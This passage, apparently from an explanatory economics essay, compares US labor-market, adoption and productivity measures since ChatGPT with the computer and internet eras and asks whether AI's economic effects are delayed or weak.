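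Regulation can also keep advanced AI from raising measured growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments will stop AI from changing housing or medicine, so that very capable tools make few people richer. Output would then grow slowly because of the law, and a reader of the growth figures could wrongly conclude that the technology was weak.

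Kokotajlo is right that growth could be a late warning, though he doesn't claim that it must be. His argument doesn't change the ratios in the table, which compare growth rates regardless of when the growth happens. But it does limit what a low ratio can show. For example, output figures for Russia in the early 1990s show a collapse, but they don't show who had gained control of the factories.

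## What the measures show for AI so far

In November 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, most economy-wide measures for the United States were still within their historical range. The mix of jobs was changing slightly faster than when computers and the internet spread, and output per hour was growing more slowly than in the postwar boom. But people had taken up generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. Labor's share of business output was the lowest since records began in 1947, though it started falling long before ChatGPT.

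### The mix of jobs since ChatGPT

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, applies the dissimilarity index to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the American unemployment rate. For each month since November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, the lab calculates what share of workers would have to change occupation to restore that November's job mix. It does the same for computers, starting in the 1980s, and for the internet, starting in the 1990s, then compares how much the job mix had changed after the same number of months in each period.

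The lab's first report, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found that the job mix had moved about 1 percentage point further from its baseline than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread. That difference is equal to about 1.6 million workers. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* calls the recent change "marginally faster" than in the earlier periods. It adds that the faster change began before ChatGPT's launch, so AI may not be the main cause. The pandemic had already moved many people between occupations.

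A gap of 1 point is also small compared with the possible errors. Because the index ignores the sign of each change, sampling errors add up instead of canceling out. Suppose 100 occupations each employ 1 percent of workers, and two surveys each reach 60,000 workers. Even if nothing changed between them, chance differences in the samples would give an index of about 2.3 percent. Averaging several months reduces the error, and the same problem affects the earlier periods. But fewer households answer the survey now than in the 1990s, which makes recent readings noisier. The gap also depends on the starting dates chosen, and nobody can say exactly when the computer age began.

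Later updates have not changed the conclusion. In its analysis of October 14, 2026, the lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Shifts in the job mix still did not clearly follow AI's arrival.

Critics such as the writer Dave Friedman point out that the index also misses changes within jobs. Revelio Labs (2026), a company that sells workforce data, reports that most of the recent change in what people do at work has happened within occupations. But the index missed such changes in the computer age too, so the omission affects the historical comparison less.

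### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for effects in a narrower group. They used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks it could help with. Their August 2026 revision, with data through June, compares workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations. Search Engine Journal's *The Junior Hiring Gap Your 2027 Marketing Budget Should Name* reports that after November 2022, employment of these workers fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three-fifths. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

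The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely than other young workers to leave or lose their jobs, and employment grew in every older age group. Earlier versions of the paper gave gaps of 13 and 16 percent, but the researchers have since changed the measure, so the three figures don't show a trend.

These results are compatible with Yale's. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of jobs in a sample of ADP firms in November 2022, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). If two-thirds of them worked in the two most exposed groups, as workers of all ages did, that two-thirds made up about 5 percent of employment. Losing 11 percent of these exposed young workers would move the dissimilarity index by less than a point, even if no older workers replaced them. Across all ages, employment was still growing by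 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed occupations, compared with 2.0 percent in the least exposed.

The main rival explanation is remote work. Jobs that AI can help with are mostly computer jobs, which people can often do from home, and new hires are harder to train and supervise at a distance. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, whose 2026 paper the Stanford lab reviews, also found that juniors' share of hiring had fallen in exposed jobs, but exposure to remote work could explain the decline. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar pattern by age, but it was no stronger in firms that encouraged their staff to use AI. By contrast, an American study by Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI compared with those that didn't.

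Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the gap remains when they allow for remote work or leave out technology firms. The timing also supports them. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), a Greek news report on the revision, notes that by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers. The gap then kept widening until mid-2026, long after the move to remote work and the peak in interest rates. But the gap shrinks by about half when the researchers compare people with similar education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

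*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among new graduates in the most exposed subjects. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. There is good evidence that young people in exposed fields have done worse than their peers, but how much of this is due to AI remains unsettled.

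White-collar work has shrunk slightly. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would imply, though the researchers caution that high interest rates and excess hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap. White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. With about 155 million jobs in total at the start, the white-collar share would have dropped from about 21 to 20 percent, a rate of roughly 2.6 points a decade. The share of American jobs in farming, and later in blue-collar work, fell by about 4 points a decade.

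### First use, regular use and reorganized production

By one measure, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country, AI is spreading far faster than earlier technologies. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated this lag for 15 technologies in 166 countries. It averaged 45 years, though it was shorter for newer technologies. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that people in more than 150 countries were using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by August 2025.

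A technology's arrival in a country is a poor measure of how much people there use it. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as Nigeria. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri found that adoption lags for older technologies had converged between poor and rich countries, but the intensity of use had diverged.

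Within the United States, personal use has also grown unusually fast. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6 percent of adults under 65 used generative AI, up 10 points in a year. Appel and colleagues estimate that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption rate that AI reached in two. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most American homes. The comparison with computers somewhat favors AI, because computers were expensive, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free.

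Surveys that ask about deeper use give much lower figures.

| What counts as use | Latest reading | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 54.6% | 2025 |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | nearly 40% | second quarter of 2026 |
| Work hours that people spend using AI | 5.2% | early 2026 |
| Work hours that generative AI saves | 2.2% | first quarter of 2026 |
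| Job tasks for which at least half of workers use it | under 3% | 2026 |

The weekly figure comes from a tracker by the writer Dror Poleg, who puts it at about 30 percent in late 2024. The share of hours spent using AI comes from TechInformed, and the estimate of time saved comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming. For the last row, Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked workers which of their tasks they used AI for (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026). For 40 percent of tasks, at least a fifth of workers used it, but according to the St. Louis Fed's summary, there were very few tasks for which most workers did.

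The figures differ because each stage takes more work than the one before. A person can try a chatbot in minutes, but using it every week requires finding tasks that it does reliably. Reorganizing production, which no survey measures well, requires a firm to redesign jobs, connect its records to the software and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

The measured share of firms using AI depends on how the survey question is worded. The US Census Bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes in the autumn of 2025. In November it broadened the question to cover any business function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Jeffrey Allen, 2026) puts the share at about 18 percent at the end of the year. Most of that increase comes from the new wording, so joining the two series would greatly exaggerate the speed of adoption.

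American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of executives in four countries, conducted at about the same time, that put business use at 69 percent. Differences in the size of firms surveyed can produce a gap this large. Suppose a country has 90 firms with 10 workers each and 10 firms with 500 workers each. If 15 percent of the small firms and 70 percent of the large ones use AI, about 20 percent of firms use it, but those firms employ 62 percent of workers.

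### Productivity and output

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output rose at a 3.7 percent rate, while hours worked hardly changed. But a single quarter is a poor guide, because figures can be revised; the same release raised the second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity grew 2.1 percent, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

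| Period | Productivity growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% | 25 years |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 26 years |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| Since late 2019 | 2.2% | 32 years |

Productivity has clearly grown faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but more slowly than in the early 2000s. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had seen no effect from AI in the national figures, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after officials revised productivity growth upward.

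According to survey data, the share of work hours saved by AI rose from 1.6 percent in early 2025 to 2.2 percent a year later. If workers used all the time they saved to produce more at their usual rate, this increase would have raised output per hour by about 0.55 percent over the year, or about a quarter of its actual growth. AI's true contribution could be lower, because people estimate their own savings and may not spend all of the saved time working. It could be higher if AI improves the quality of work or does tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

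Comparisons between industries give mixed results. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that industries using more AI had faster productivity growth in Europe and the United States, but could not establish that AI was the cause. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) found that productivity growth also appeared higher in American sectors more exposed to AI. But the differences between sectors had been fairly steady over time, so they may have little to do with recent AI.

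Output growth is also hard to interpret because building AI itself counts as output. Spending on software, computers and data centers has added noticeably to American growth since 2025, though imports of equipment offset much of it. This spending would add to growth even if the data centers turned out to be useless.

### Why AI is growing faster than the economy

AI's capabilities have grown at a very different rate. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures software tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, doubling about every five months. But a task that is twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much, and many jobs are nothing like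 software development.

AI companies' revenue has also grown very fast. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). By August 2026 it exceeded $40 billion, according to The Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's exceeded $65 billion that month, according to one unnamed source cited in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. The two companies' combined annualized revenue equals about a third of 1 percent of American output. If it doubled in a year and all of it counted as American output, it would add only about a third of a percentage point to growth.

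One interpretation of the contrast is that the economic effects will come later, as they did with electricity. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) noted that American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s. Electricity did not overtake steam until about 1920, and the transition lasted into the 1940s, as owners gradually rebuilt their factories.

Measured productivity may even fall at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm with 100 workers gives 10 of them a year to redesign its work around AI, and its sales drop from $20 million to $18 million. Measured output per worker falls by 10 percent, because statisticians don't count the new way of working as output. If the redesign succeeds, productivity later rises without any further investment, and the figures then overstate the improvement.

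The other interpretation is that AI's capabilities translate only weakly into output. A programmer might spend 30 percent of her time writing code. If AI doubles her coding speed, it saves 15 percent of her hours, and she could produce about 18 percent more. But if a manager with no spare time has to approve every change, the firm releases no more software than before. Daron Acemoglu's low forecast rests on similar doubts about how many tasks AI can profitably do. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that American executives perceive larger productivity gains from AI than their firms' figures show. The difference could reflect wishful thinking or gains that firms have yet to turn into sales.

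Both interpretations roughly fit the figures after four years, so the present data don't show which is right. They differ on what should happen as use deepens. If the effects are merely delayed, productivity should rise more in the firms and industries that have reorganized most. If capability translates weakly into output, the share of hours spent using AI could rise from 5 to 25 percent without much change in productivity. The comparison with electricity becomes less convincing if its supporters never say how long the delay should last.

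### Readings outside the historical range

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators that should change if AI causes explosive growth. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the two is capital's share of income, which should approach 100 percent if machines replace nearly all labor. But that share has been rising for decades, so a new record is weak evidence about AI. Labor's share of business output was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026. It would have to fall much faster than its earlier trend to suggest a new cause.

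For growth and jobs, the comparison episodes suggest rough thresholds.

| Measure | Latest American reading | Outside the American range | Outside the range of market economies in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour or per head, per year | 2.2% per hour since 2019 | above 4% for five years | above 8% for 20 years |
| Share of jobs lost by one broad kind of work, per decade | about 2.6 points, for white-collar work | above 5 points | above 16 points |
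| Workers in occupations shrinking faster than retirement alone would cause | most exposed occupations still growing overall | – | more than a quarter of the workforce within a decade |

With 40-year careers, retirement alone shrinks an occupation by about 2.5 percent a year at first. Employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI has been falling faster, at 3.8 percent a year, but they are a small part of the workforce in those jobs. If employment fell that fast among workers of every age, the decline would resemble that of the handloom weavers but affect a much larger group.

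Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale lab, told Rogelberg (*If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, 2026) that a real disruption would cause a very large change in the job mix and keep people from exposed jobs unemployed for longer. She expects the next recession to be the main test, because it would give firms a stronger reason to replace workers with AI.

A larger acceleration would show up in the figures sooner. If growth in output per hour rose from 2.2 to 3 percent a year, the difference in any one quarter would be about the size of the latest revision, and economists might argue about it for years. Growth of 30 percent a year would be unmistakable within a quarter or two.
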